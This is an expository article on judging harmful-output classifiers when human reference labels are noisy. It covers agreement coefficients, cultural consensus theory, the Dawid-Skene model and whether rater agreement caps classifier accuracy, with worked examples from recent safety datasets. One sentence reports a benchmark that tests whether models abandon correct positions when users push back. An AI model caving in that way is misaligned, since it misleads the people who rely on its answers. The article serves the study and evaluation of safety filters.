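# Estimating how accurate a harmful-content classifier can get from how far human raters agree

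## Harmful-output classifiers, their reference labels and measures of agreement

A harmful-output classifier is a model that takes an AI system's output, usually with the user's prompt, and predicts whether the output breaks a written policy. Developers use these classifiers to block flagged answers before they reach the user and to measure how often a new system breaks the policy. Before relying on a classifier, developers run it on outputs that people or other models have already labelled and count how often its predictions match the labels. But the labels contain mistakes, and careful readers disagree about some outputs, so when a classifier's score stops rising, the cause may be the classifier or the labels. One way to investigate is to use the rate at which the human labellers agree with one another, which many datasets already report, to estimate how accurate they are and how high a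 classifier could score against their labels.

The policy is usually a list of defined hazards. Several recent datasets and classifiers follow the list from MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks. This list includes violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, privacy and defamation. For crimes and weapons, a response violates the policy if it enables or encourages the act, or gives instructions for it.

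### Reading outputs and reading prompts

Some classifiers read only the prompt, so their label can differ from a label on the response. A request for a bomb recipe breaks the policy even if the system refuses, but the refusal itself does not. *WildGuard* (2024), an open moderation model, classifies harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals as separate tasks.

The label for a prompt often differs from the label for its answer. In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) assembled 8,270 prompts that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful, wrote each one in six varieties of Arabic, and gave them to three Arabic-language models. A perfect prompt classifier would have flagged all of these exchanges. The best output classifier in the study flagged between 4.4% and 19.8% of the answers, depending on the model that wrote them. Answers are also harder to judge than prompts.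 An answer can discuss a dangerous subject in general terms and do no harm, or it can contain the working detail that a malicious user lacks, and much of the difficulty is in judging answers between these two. Some classifiers have a third label, "controversial", for such answers.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Amodei, whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards that developers put in place and on how they test them. Output filters are one such safeguard, and a developer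 that holds models back on safety grounds needs to know why a filter scores poorly. If bad labels lower the score, the developer may be waiting for an improvement that has already happened. If the classifier is at fault, harmful answers will get through after release.

### Where the reference labels come from

An output's true label is the one it would get from someone who applied the written policy correctly and with full information. This label is usually unobserved. The reference label is the one developers score the classifier against, and label noise is the difference between the two.

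The cheapest reference label is one rater's judgement. Abdelnasser and colleagues had two raters label a random 500 of their 10,754 candidate prompts, and one rater label each of the remaining 10,254. A common alternative is a majority vote among several raters. Another is adjudication, a second and more careful review that settles conflicts. For 1,440 model responses in the same project, two experts labelled every response independently and a third person decided the cases on which they differed.

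Models can serve as raters too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 screened the SalamahBench prompts, a person decided the cases where they disagreed, and another person then checked the combined set. Adding more models does not guarantee a better label. When Abdelnasser and colleagues let three classifiers vote on the 1,440 responses, the majority matched the adjudicated human label 67.8% of the time, while the best classifier alone matched it 84.7% of the time. The two weaker classifiers missed most of the harmful responses and outvoted the one that caught them.

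### Error rates

The best classifier was Qwen3Guard, which the team ran in a strict setting that treats "controversial" as unsafe. Its reported accuracy and recall imply the following counts.

| | Reference label: unsafe | Reference label: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the response | 543 | 153 | 696 |
| Classifier passes the response | 67 | 677 | 744 |
| Total | 610 | 830 | 1,440 |

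Accuracy is the share of all responses on which the classifier and the reference label match, (543 + 677) / 1,440, or 84.7%. The false positive rate is the share of safe responses that the classifier flags, 153 / 830, or 18.4%. The false negative rate is the share of unsafe responses that it passes, 67 / 610, or 11.0%. Recall is the share of unsafe responses that it catches, which is 1 minus the false negative rate, or 89.0%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 543 / 696, or 78.0%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.83 and falls sharply if either is low.

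Accuracy alone can make a classifier look useful even when it catches few unsafe responses. PolyGuard, another of the three, reached 59.0% accuracy on the same responses, but it caught only 41 of the 610 unsafe ones, a recall of 6.7%. A program that passed every response would have reached 57.6% accuracy, the share of safe responses in the set.

Precision has a different weakness because it depends on prevalence, the share of items that are truly harmful. Unsafe responses make up 42% of this set because the team drew about half the sample from responses that at least one classifier had flagged. If Qwen3Guard kept the same two error rates on 10,000 outputs of which only 100 were harmful, it would catch 89 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 1,825 of the 9,900 safe ones, so fewer than one in twenty of its flags would be correct. Accuracy would change little, to about 82%.

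All of these rates measure mismatches with the reference label, so some of the 153 "false positives" may be errors by the raters rather than the classifier.

### Percent agreement, kappa and rare harm

The same kind of table can compare two raters with each other. The simplest summary is percent agreement, the share of items on which both give the same label. Its drawback is that two raters who hardly look at the items will still agree often if both nearly always choose "safe". Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

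$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random, at their own usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the same agreement as chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

James (2026) describes the related measures in *Counting on Consensus*. Fleiss' kappa also corrects for chance agreement and works with any fixed number of raters per item. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be computed when labels are missing, and on an ordered scale it can penalize small disagreements less than large ones. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as Cohen's formula but replaces P_e with a baseline that shrinks as one label comes to dominate, whereas kappa's grows. AC2 is the version for ordered scales.

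The choice of agreement measure matters a lot when harm is rare. For example, suppose two raters label two pools of 1,000 outputs, one about half harmful and the other almost entirely safe. In each pool, they disagree on 50 outputs, with each rater flagging 25 that the other doesn't.

| Pool | Both flag | Only one flags | Both pass | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About half harmful | 475 | 50 | 475 | 95% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
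| Almost all safe | 1 | 50 | 949 | 95% | 0.01 | 0.95 |

In the second pool each rater flags 26 outputs, or 2.6%. If the raters flagged at random at that rate, they would both pass an output with probability 0.974 × 0.974 and both flag it with probability 0.026 × 0.026. These add up to a P_e of about 94.9%. Observed agreement is less than a tenth of a percentage point higher, so kappa is close to zero.

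The 95% agreement figure does not show that the raters flagged 51 outputs between them and agreed on only one, which is a serious failing in a dataset meant to identify harmful outputs. But the kappa of 0.01 does not prove that the raters were guessing, because kappa also depends on how common harmful outputs are. If two raters each mislabel 2.5% of both harmful and safe items, and their errors are independent, they agree on about 95% of items in any pool. Their kappa is 0.90 when half the items are harmful, 0.27 when 1% are, and zero when none are. A low kappa on a skewed pool can therefore mean that the raters cannot recognise harm, or that the pool held too few harmful items to tell whether they can.

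The AC1 of 0.95 for the second pool is as uninformative about the 51 flagged outputs as the raw percentage was. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) notes that chance agreement is never observed directly, and that each coefficient derives it from a particular model of how raters would assign labels. Switching from kappa to AC1 therefore replaces one model with another and does not correct the first. The four counts behind the coefficients fit on one line and are more useful than any of the coefficients.

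*BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, shows this effect in real data. Two raters checked question-and-answer pairs, and each labelled 95% of them "agree". Their labels matched on 90.4% of the pairs, but chance agreement was 90.5%, so kappa was −0.011, while AC1 was 0.894. *BanTMedQA* reports all of these figures and does not claim high chance-corrected agreement. This is more careful than usual, since a review of 591 language datasets, cited by James, found that many papers report kappa-type figures without accounting for label imbalance.

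### Agreement in recent safety datasets

Two recent projects, SalamahBench and *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), report agreement in enough detail to compare. *Alignment Drift* studies how harmful the answers of successive commercial models are. In two phases, Ford, Van Doren and Dix gave eight models 726 prompts that professional testers had written to provoke harmful answers. They collected 82,256 ratings on a scale from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful"), with a dozen or more for each answer. The table shows results for three of the eight models.

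| Items | Raters | Question | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 prompts (SalamahBench) | 2 experts | Is the prompt harmful? | 94.4% | kappa 0.82 |
| 1,440 model responses (SalamahBench) | 2 experts | Is the response safe or unsafe? | 85.8% | kappa 0.71, AC1 0.72 |
| 726 GPT-4o responses (Ford and colleagues) | pool of 17 | How harmful, from 1 to 5? | 79.3% | alpha 0.94, AC2 0.95 |
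| 726 Claude Sonnet 4.5 responses (Ford and colleagues) | pool of 12 | How harmful, from 1 to 5? | 70.8% | alpha 0.36, AC2 0.96 |
| 726 Pixtral 12B responses (Ford and colleagues) | pool of 17 | How harmful, from 1 to 5? | 45.7% | alpha 0.69, AC2 0.77 |

The SalamahBench raters agreed noticeably less about responses than about prompts. Outputs may well be harder to judge, but the two samples also differ in make-up. The prompts came from collections of harmful prompts, and both raters called 390 of the 500 harmful, while the responses came from a sample that the team had enriched with suspicious cases. Agreement also depends on the number of available labels. When the experts chose among three safety labels for the same 1,440 responses, agreement dropped to 78.1% and kappa to 0.60.

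The experts also recorded whether each response was a refusal. They agreed on this 90.8% of the time, compared with 85.8% for safety, but kappa was lower, at 0.67 compared with 0.71. They also recorded which variety of Arabic the model had answered in. They agreed on this 98.1% of the time, but kappa was only 0.42 because nearly all the answers were in the standard written language. Ranking the three tasks by kappa therefore gives the reverse of their order by percent agreement.

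Rare harm does not explain every low coefficient. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 received almost the same share of "not at all harmful" ratings, about 81% each, but their alphas are 0.94 and 0.36 respectively. Raters mostly gave their high ratings to the same GPT-4o answers, but agreed much less on which of Claude's answers should get them. Ford and colleagues attribute this to real ambiguity in the answers rather than careless rating. They point out that most disagreements were a single step apart on the five-point scale, most often between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful". AC2 is therefore very high, because it gives credit for near misses. But that single step may decide the correct label for a yes-or-no classifier, since a policy that forbids any harm would allow answers with the first rating and prohibit those with the second. An agreement figure also cannot show whether the raters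 made mistakes or followed different norms about what counts as harmful.

### A score that stops rising

On the 1,440 SalamahBench responses, the best classifier matched the adjudicated label, which a third person helped to settle, 84.7% of the time. The two human experts had matched each other 85.8% of the time before discussing anything. Because the two percentages measure different kinds of agreement, their closeness does not show that the experts' disagreement limited the classifier's score or that the classifier has gone as far as the labels allow.

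When accuracy stops improving, the score alone cannot show whether the labels or the classifiers are at fault. Suppose a developer trains three classifiers, each larger than the last, and all three score 90% on the same benchmark. If a tenth of the reference labels are wrong, a classifier that applied the policy perfectly would also score 90%, and the money should go into better labels. If the labels are sound, each of the three classifiers misjudges one output in ten, and relabelling will not help.

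## Estimating how accurate raters are from their agreement alone

Without the true labels, a developer cannot count the raters' mistakes. Anthropologists have the same difficulty when they question people about a culture without knowing the right answers themselves. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) shows how to estimate both each person's knowledge and the right answers from the pattern of agreement alone. The method, which is the core of cultural consensus theory, relies on people who know a subject agreeing with one another more than people who are guessing. For example, tennis players agree with one another about tennis more than non-players do.

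### From agreement to accuracy

The theory rests on three assumptions. First, each item has a single true label that applies to all raters, although *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) deals with groups that have no single set of correct answers. Second, raters' errors are conditionally independent, which means that, given an item's true label, one rater getting it wrong doesn't change the chance that another does. Third, each rater has the same chance of knowing the answer on every item, so no item is harder than another.

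A rater's competence, written D, is the probability that the rater knows the true label and does not have to guess. Suppose the label is yes or no and a guessing rater picks each half the time. The rater is then right whenever they know the answer and on half of the remaining items:

$$\text{accuracy} = D + \frac{1-D}{2} = \frac{1+D}{2}$$

Two raters i and j both know the answer with probability D_i × D_j, and in that case their labels match. On all other items at least one of them is guessing, and an even guess matches the other rater's label half the time. Their expected agreement is therefore

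$$m_{ij} = D_i D_j + \frac{1 - D_i D_j}{2} = \frac{1 + D_i D_j}{2}$$

which rearranges to

$$D_i D_j = 2m_{ij} - 1$$

Multiplying the two competences assumes that whether one rater knows an item is independent of whether the other does. If both raters tended to know the same items, they would agree more often than this formula predicts.

The agreement rate between two raters gives one equation with two unknowns, their competences. For instance, the two SalamahBench experts agreed on 85.8% of responses, so the product of their competences is 0.716. Two raters who are each 92.3% accurate would produce that agreement rate, but so would one perfect rater and one who is 85.8% accurate.

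A third rater makes the problem solvable. Multiplying the equation for raters 1 and 2 by the equation for raters 1 and 3, and dividing by the one for raters 2 and 3, cancels everything except the square of D_1:

$$D_1 = \sqrt{\frac{(2m_{12}-1)(2m_{13}-1)}{2m_{23}-1}}$$

Suppose three raters label the same outputs and agree at these rates.

| Pair | Agreement m | 2m − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters 1 and 2 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
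| Raters 1 and 3 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Raters 2 and 3 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Rater 1's competence is √(0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48) = √0.81 = 0.9. Dividing 0.72 and 0.54 by 0.9 gives 0.8 for rater 2 and 0.6 for rater 3. These competences correspond to accuracies of 95%, 90% and 80%. Rater 1 is right on 95% of items but agrees with each colleague on at most 86%, because the colleagues' mistakes also lower agreement.

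These estimates also have sampling error. With 1,000 items, the standard error on rater 1's accuracy is about one percentage point. With 100 items, it is about three and a half points, which is too large to say with any confidence that rater 1 is more accurate than rater 2.

### Combining the votes

All three raters are right on 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 68.4% of items. Only rater 3 is wrong on 17.1%, only rater 2 on 7.6% and only rater 1 on 3.6%. The majority is right in all four cases, so a majority vote gives the correct label 96.7% of the time, a little more often than the best rater alone.

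Competence estimates can also be used to weight the raters' votes. Romney and colleagues used Bayes' theorem to derive a weight of ln[(1 + D)/(1 − D)] for each vote, which is the logarithm of the odds that the rater is right. Here the weights are 2.94, 2.20 and 1.39. Raters 2 and 3 together outweigh rater 1, so the weighted vote always gives the same label as the majority. If rater 1 were right 98% of the time, that rater's weight would be 3.89, enough to overrule the other two.

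Even when the weights change no label, they show how likely each label is to be correct. A unanimous label has a 99.9% chance of being correct, but the chance is only 65% when raters 2 and 3 outvote rater 1. A developer who can afford a few expert reviews could use them on the items where raters 2 and 3 outvote rater 1.

### Fitting a larger panel

Four raters form six pairs, which gives six equations for four competences. With real data, no set of competences satisfies all six equations exactly. Romney and colleagues show this with four students, labelled P, Q, R and S in the table, who answered 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions.

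| Pair | Agreement | 2m − 1 | Product of fitted competences |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 67.5% | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| P and R | 62.5% | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| P and S | 55.0% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Q and R | 85.0% | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Q and S | 52.5% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| R and S | 57.5% | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Applying the three-rater formula to Q gives 0.99 when P and R are the other two raters, 0.42 with P and S, and 0.48 with R and S. Student S was close to guessing, and with only 40 questions an agreement rate near 50% is mostly noise. Factor analysis reduces this problem by using all the pairs at once. The version Romney and colleagues chose uses least squares to find a competence for each rater, so that the product of each pair's competences is as close as possible to the observed value for that pair. It gave competences of 0.36, 0.90, 0.76 and 0.12. The students' actual scores, adjusted for guessing, were 0.35,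 0.80, 0.80 and 0.25.

Factor analysis can also check the assumptions. It splits the table of corrected agreements into layers, each built from one number per rater. Each layer has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the table the layer accounts for. If the assumptions hold, the first layer is competence and the rest is sampling noise. Romney and colleagues asked that the first layer have no negative values and an eigenvalue "several times" the second. Later users adopted a rule of thumb of about three to one, though work on a Bayesian version of the model supports a larger ratio.

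The check passed in one survey in a Guatemalan town and failed in another. When 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious, the first layer accounted for 69% of the variance and the next for 8%. When 23 people sorted the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold medicine, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative values on the first layer. Romney and colleagues concluded that these people shared no common belief about hot and cold medicines, so there was no answer key to estimate.

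The method did well when Romney and colleagues tested it on questions with known answers. They gave the general-knowledge test to 41 students, and the competences inferred from agreement correlated at 0.93 with those computed from the real answers. In two university examinations, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.89. The inferred competences on the general-knowledge test were slightly too high, averaging 0.54 against 0.49 from the real answers. The consensus label was right on 39 of the 40 questions and wrong on one, where most students believed a false statement that an actor named Burton had played Spartacus. The first eigenvalue was still five times the second, so a data set can pass the check even when it contains a shared error.

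Romney and colleagues calculated that nine raters who are each right 85% of the time are enough to determine the correct answer to 95% of yes-or-no items with at least 99% confidence. Safety datasets more often have two or three raters per item.

### Separate rates for missed harm and false alarms

Giving each rater a single competence value is too coarse when harm is rare. It implies that a rater who misses 2% of harmful outputs also wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, but real raters usually have a higher rate of one error than the other. An earlier model, from Dawid and Skene (1979), *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, doesn't have this restriction. For yes-or-no labels, it estimates each rater's rates of missed harm and false alarms, along with the prevalence of harm. With more than two labels, it estimates a table for each rater of how often they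 assign each label to items of each true type. Raters don't have to be people. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) treats each pairing of a language model with a prompt as a separate rater.

One of Dawid and Skene's examples had five anaesthetists judging whether patients were fit for surgery. A simpler medical case shows how their model works. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, analysed the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers independently recorded whether they saw thickening of the lining around the lungs. Nobody had a definitive diagnosis to check their readings against, and the condition was uncommon, as harmful outputs usually are.

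| Readers who reported thickening | Men | Fitted probability of true thickening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,513 | 0.1% |
| Only reader 1 | 23 | 27% |
| Only reader 2 | 59 | 6% |
| Only reader 3 | 21 | 27% |
| Readers 1 and 2 | 12 | 95% |
| Readers 1 and 3 | 19 | 99% |
| Readers 2 and 3 | 11 | 95% |
| All three | 34 | over 99.9% |

The last column follows from the error rates that Walter and Irwig estimated. Expectation-maximisation, the procedure that Dawid and Skene described as "slow but sure", reaches such rates by going back and forth between the labels and the raters:

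1. Start with provisional labels, such as the majority vote. At least two readers reported thickening in 76 men.
2. Work out each reader's error rates as if those labels were true. Reader 1 missed 11 of the 76 (14.5%) and raised a false alarm on 23 of the other 1,616 men (1.4%).
3. Use the error rates and the prevalence to compute, for each combination of votes, the probability that the man truly has thickening. Take the men whom only reader 1 flagged. The odds before any votes are 76 to 1,616. Reader 1's flag multiplies them by 60, because that reader flags 85.5% of true cases and 1.4% of the rest. The other two readers' passes multiply them by 0.26 and 0.16. The result is a probability of about 10%.
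4. Work out the error rates again, with each man counted fractionally. The 23 men whom only reader 1 flagged now count as 2.4 true cases and 20.6 healthy men. Reader 1's miss rate rises to 17%.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 is the expectation step, and step 4 is the maximisation step because its new rates make the fractional labels most likely. Walter and Irwig maximised the same likelihood numerically and obtained the rates below. The last column gives the single-competence formula's results for the same X-rays.

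| Reader | Missed cases, against majority vote | Missed cases, fitted | False alarms, fitted | Accuracy from the single-competence formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 23.5% | 1.1% | 97.9% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 35.6% | 3.5% | 95.2% |
| 3 | 15.8% | 25.1% | 1.0% | 98.0% |

The single-competence formula gets overall accuracy about right but badly underestimates how often readers miss sick men. It implies that a reader with a competence of 0.96 misses about 2% of true cases, but the two-rate model estimates that reader 1 misses nearly a quarter. Overall accuracy mostly reflects how readers rate healthy men, who made up about 95% of the group. Safe outputs would have the same effect in a pool where harm is rare.

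Majority voting also makes the readers look more accurate than they are. It gives 76 true cases, compared with about 92 in the fitted model, because some men with thickening were flagged by only one reader or by none. When all three readers miss such a man, each is credited with a correct label.

The miss rates are far less certain than the false-alarm rates. Reader 1's miss rate of 23.5% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, while the standard error for false alarms is below half a point. The miss rate depends on only about 92 men, and nobody knows for certain which men they are. Similarly, adding more safe outputs to a pool would do little to make the estimated miss rate more precise.

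Using separate rates for safe and unsafe responses also changes how much each vote counts. In SalamahBench, PolyGuard passed 93% of the unsafe responses and about 97.5% of the safe ones, so a pass from PolyGuard is almost no evidence that a response is safe. The plain majority vote gave that pass full weight, but weighting votes by these rates would give it almost none.

### What three raters leave untested

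With three raters, each item falls into one of eight combinations of votes. The eight counts must add up to the number of items, so seven of them are free to vary. The two-rate model also has seven unknowns: three miss rates, three false-alarm rates and the prevalence. Walter and Irwig give the general count.

| Raters | Free observations | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |
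| 5 | 31 | 11 |

Three raters are thus the fewest that yield a full set of estimates, but they leave no spare data for testing the model. The fitted rates for the X-ray readers reproduce all eight counts, but the model would also have fit many other sets of counts, including ones from readers who copied each other. Walter and Irwig point out that their results are also consistent with readers 1 and 3 tending to make the same mistakes. Shared errors make raters look more accurate than they are, which is one reason Uebersax (1989), in *Validity Inferences from Interobserver Agreement*, describes the results of such methods as either direct estimates of accuracy or upper bounds on it.

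A fourth rater leaves six spare observations, so a developer can test whether the predicted counts match the real ones. Walter and Irwig warn that this test may have little power to detect a violation. A poor fit also does not reveal its cause, since dependence between raters is only one way the model can fail.

Another ambiguity remains however many raters there are. If the two true labels are swapped throughout the model, every combination of votes keeps the same probability, so the model fits equally well. In the swapped version of the X-ray example, 94.6% of the men have thickened linings, and reader 1 misses 98.9% of them while raising false alarms on 76.5% of the healthy men. In the single-competence model, the swap reverses the sign of every competence, which leaves the product of any two unchanged. Romney and colleagues exclude the swapped version by not allowing negative competence.

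The usual remedy for the two-rate model is to assume that raters flag harmful items more often than safe ones. This assumption is mild, and even PolyGuard satisfies it, but it comes from outside the votes, so agreement alone is never quite enough. A small set of items with trusted labels would settle the question directly. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses this approach, combining a few expert labels with many cheap ones to correct for a judge model's error rates.

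### Uses with language models and harmful content

Few studies have applied cultural consensus theory to language models, and they are recent. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) gave ten models questions on twelve subjects from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They prompted each model in six ways to answer as a person from each of ten countries would, and compared the results with those of human respondents.

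Survey questions about values have no true answer, so Pothugunta and Lalor's competence score, unlike the D derived above, measures how closely a respondent follows the majority pattern. They also rescale it against the highest scores in the group, and they caution that a high score does not mean better knowledge of a culture.

They also fitted people and models separately. On perceptions of science and technology, the models agreed among themselves more than people did, with the first layer explaining 15 to 20 percentage points more of the variance for the models. Yet the models' consensus answer matched the human one on only 36% of questions in ethnically diverse countries and 48% in more homogeneous ones. A panel of models can therefore look highly competent when judged by its own agreement, even though its answers often differ from those of the people it is meant to stand in for. Some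 of the models' agreement may also come from the study's design, since each model contributed six of the 60 sets of answers.

The Dawid-Skene model is more common in this field. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits it to yes-or-no verdicts from language-model judges and uses the fitted probabilities to rank items by how likely their verdicts are to be wrong. However, in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Dawid-Skene did worse than a majority vote on one dataset, where the judges' errors were strongly correlated.

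The closest application to harmful content is to posts written by people. *Can we get smarter than majority vote?* (Shin and Schoenauer Sebag, 2022) used about 1.9 million labels on roughly 380,000 tweets to train classifiers for "marginally abusive" posts. A classifier trained on labels from the Dawid-Skene model scored 0.6861 on a summary of precision and recall, which was not significantly different from the 0.6854 scored by one trained on majority-vote labels. But the test labels also came from majority votes, so correcting the majority's mistakes could not have raised a method's score. *Learning and enforcing a cultural consensus in online communities* (Gürkan and Suchow) extended cultural consensus theory to online communities to study how members learn the norms that moderators enforce.

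No published work appears to apply cultural consensus theory to harmful-output classifiers, either to estimate raters' accuracy or to work out how high a classifier could score. Builders of safety datasets tend to use simpler rules. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training such classifiers, labels responses by a majority vote of three language models. *ForeSight* (2026), a method for predicting harmful outputs early, also uses three judge models but keeps only responses on which all three agree.

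*ForeSight* reports how many judges flagged each response, which is enough for a rough estimate of the judges' accuracy. The table shows the counts for two small models that answered the same 550 prompts.

| Responses from | No judge flags | One flags | Two flag | Three flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 269 | 62 | 60 | 159 |
| Qwen3 8B | 458 | 46 | 37 | 9 |

The counts don't show which judge flagged which response, so the fit has to assume that all three judges have the same two error rates. The two-rate model estimates that 40% of the Llama responses are harmful, and that each judge catches 89% of those and wrongly flags 6% of the safe ones. It estimates that 20% of the Qwen responses are harmful, and that each judge catches only 44% of those and never flags a safe one.

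The same three models were the judges both times. The harmful Qwen responses may have been much harder to recognise. Alternatively, most of the responses that the fitted model counted as harmful may have been safe but borderline, with scattered flags that the model treated as harm the other judges had missed. Counts from three judges are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The number of Qwen responses classed as harmful also depends heavily on the rule, with 9 by unanimous vote, 46 by majority vote and about 112 by the fitted model.

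## Whether rater agreement caps a classifier's accuracy

A classifier can score higher than the rate at which two human raters agree, but many developers treat that rate as the limit. Delaval, Yang and colleagues (2025) do so in *ToxiFrench*, a dataset of comments from French forums. Two annotators agreed on about 90% of a balanced sample of 500 comments, and Delaval and colleagues conclude that about 90% is the upper bound for any toxicity classifier on their data. They use this bound to explain why the models they tested levelled off at around 85%. A developer who accepts this reasoning may stop work on a classifier that could still improve.

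### Three different ceilings

A ceiling is the highest score a classifier could reach on a stated measure against stated labels, so it changes when the labels change. People use the word for the limit on agreement with a single rater, on the score against a consensus label, and on accuracy against the true label. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) separates scoring against a random rater from scoring against a majority vote because each has its own limit.

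The earlier worked example shows how far apart these limits can be. Its three raters are right on 95%, 90% and 80% of items, and their errors are independent.

| Labels used for scoring | Score of a classifier that is always right |
|---|---|
| Rater 1's labels | 95% |
| Rater 2's labels | 90% |
| Rater 3's labels | 80% |
| Majority vote of the three | 96.7% |
| True labels | 100% |

No two of these raters agree on more than 86% of items. A perfect classifier would score 80% against rater 3, which is higher than the 77% and 74% that the other two raters score against rater 3. It would score at least 86% against each of those two.

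### The case for agreement as a ceiling

Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, defended the agreement ceiling with an unusually large body of data. They studied more than 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages, which annotators had labelled negative, neutral or positive. Their argument has three steps:

1. A classifier learns from human labels, so the quality of those labels limits its performance.
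2. The rate at which annotators agree measures the quality of the labels.
3. When the same measure is used for both, agreement is therefore an approximate upper bound on the classifier's score.

Mozetič and colleagues' main evidence is that some classifiers stopped improving just below the level of agreement between annotators. They trained a Polish classifier on more and more tweets, and its alpha peaked at 0.536 after 150,000 tweets, while the annotators' alpha was 0.571. A Slovenian classifier peaked at 0.459 after 70,000 tweets, against 0.485 for the annotators. They concluded that further labelling is not worthwhile once a classifier gets this close, at least until people start tweeting about something new.

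Mozetič and colleagues' data also contain exceptions, where classifiers scored above the annotators' agreement. The Polish and Slovenian classifiers did so on an F1 measure. The Bulgarian classifier reached an alpha of 0.378, compared with the annotators' 0.367, and the German one exceeded the annotators' 0.344 even with little training data. They respond that an alpha below 0.4 is too low to estimate the limit. But a classifier for tweets about Dow Jones shares also slightly exceeded its annotators' alpha, which was 0.438.

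Another possible explanation for the plateaus is that the classifiers had the same weaknesses. Five of the six that Mozetič and colleagues compared were support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, and the sixth was a similarly simple model.

The French data have a similar problem. The second annotator accepted 97% of the first annotator's "toxic" labels but only 84% of the "non-toxic" ones, which suggests that the second annotator had a stricter standard, more than it suggests random error. When the first annotator relabelled 500 comments, 97–98% of the new labels matched the old ones, although the annotator was unsure about nearly a tenth of the comments. A classifier that learned the first annotator's standard could therefore score well above 90% against that annotator's labels.

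### Why agreement understates the ceiling

Suppose two raters are each right on 90% of yes-or-no items and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%. A classifier that is always right scores 90% against either rater's labels. This is higher than the raters' agreement with each other because only the rater makes mistakes in that comparison.

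| Accuracy of each rater | Agreement between the raters | Perfect classifier's agreement with either rater |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 95% |
| 99% | 98% | 99% |

An imperfect classifier can also exceed the rate at which raters agree with each other. If their errors are independent, a classifier with accuracy a and a rater with accuracy p agree on ap + (1 − a)(1 − p) of items. Raters who are 90% accurate therefore agree with each other on 82% of items. A classifier that is 90% accurate also agrees with them on 82%, and one that is 95% accurate agrees with them on 86%. A classifier that matches the raters' agreement rate is thus as accurate as they are, and it can still become more accurate.

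Agreement sets one strict limit on a classifier's average score against two raters, but that limit is higher than the agreement rate. When the raters give an item different yes-or-no labels, any classifier matches exactly one of them. Its average score is then 50% on those items and at most 100% on the rest. If the raters agree on a share m of items, the limit is (1 + m)/2. This is 91% at 82% agreement, and 92.9% for the two SalamahBench experts, who agreed on 85.8% of responses. The limit doesn't depend on who is right or on whether errors are independent.

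The same arithmetic can separate a classifier's mismatches from the raters' disagreements. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, three pairs of annotators each judged whether 30 responses broke a rule. The pairs agreed on 88.9% of the 90 responses. A model judge agreed with individual annotators in 86.7% of 180 comparisons. *EUDAIMONIA* interprets this to mean that the judge is about as consistent with people as people are with each other.

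These percentages imply that the annotators disagreed on 10 responses and that the judge had 24 mismatches with individual annotators. Ten of the mismatches were unavoidable, because any label the judge gave would contradict one annotator when the two disagreed. The other 14 come from seven responses on which both annotators gave the same label and the judge gave the opposite one, so disagreement between the annotators can't explain them.

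*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether models abandon their positions when a user argues against them, draws a stronger conclusion from similar figures. On 30 items, two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.395 and with a model judge at 0.405 to 0.469. The paper takes this as a sign that most errors come from ambiguous labels rather than a systematic failure of the judge. But if the people are often wrong, a judge can match their agreement rate and still make many mistakes of its own. The differences between the kappas are also far too small to interpret with 30 items.

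Agreement also understates the ceiling when there is no single right answer and the classifier is scored against a randomly chosen rater. The classifier then does best by giving each item its most popular label. If 80% of raters would call an output safe, the label "safe" matches a random rater 80% of the time, but two random raters agree only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The most popular label's share is never smaller than the agreement rate, so the ceiling is at least as high as the agreement rate.

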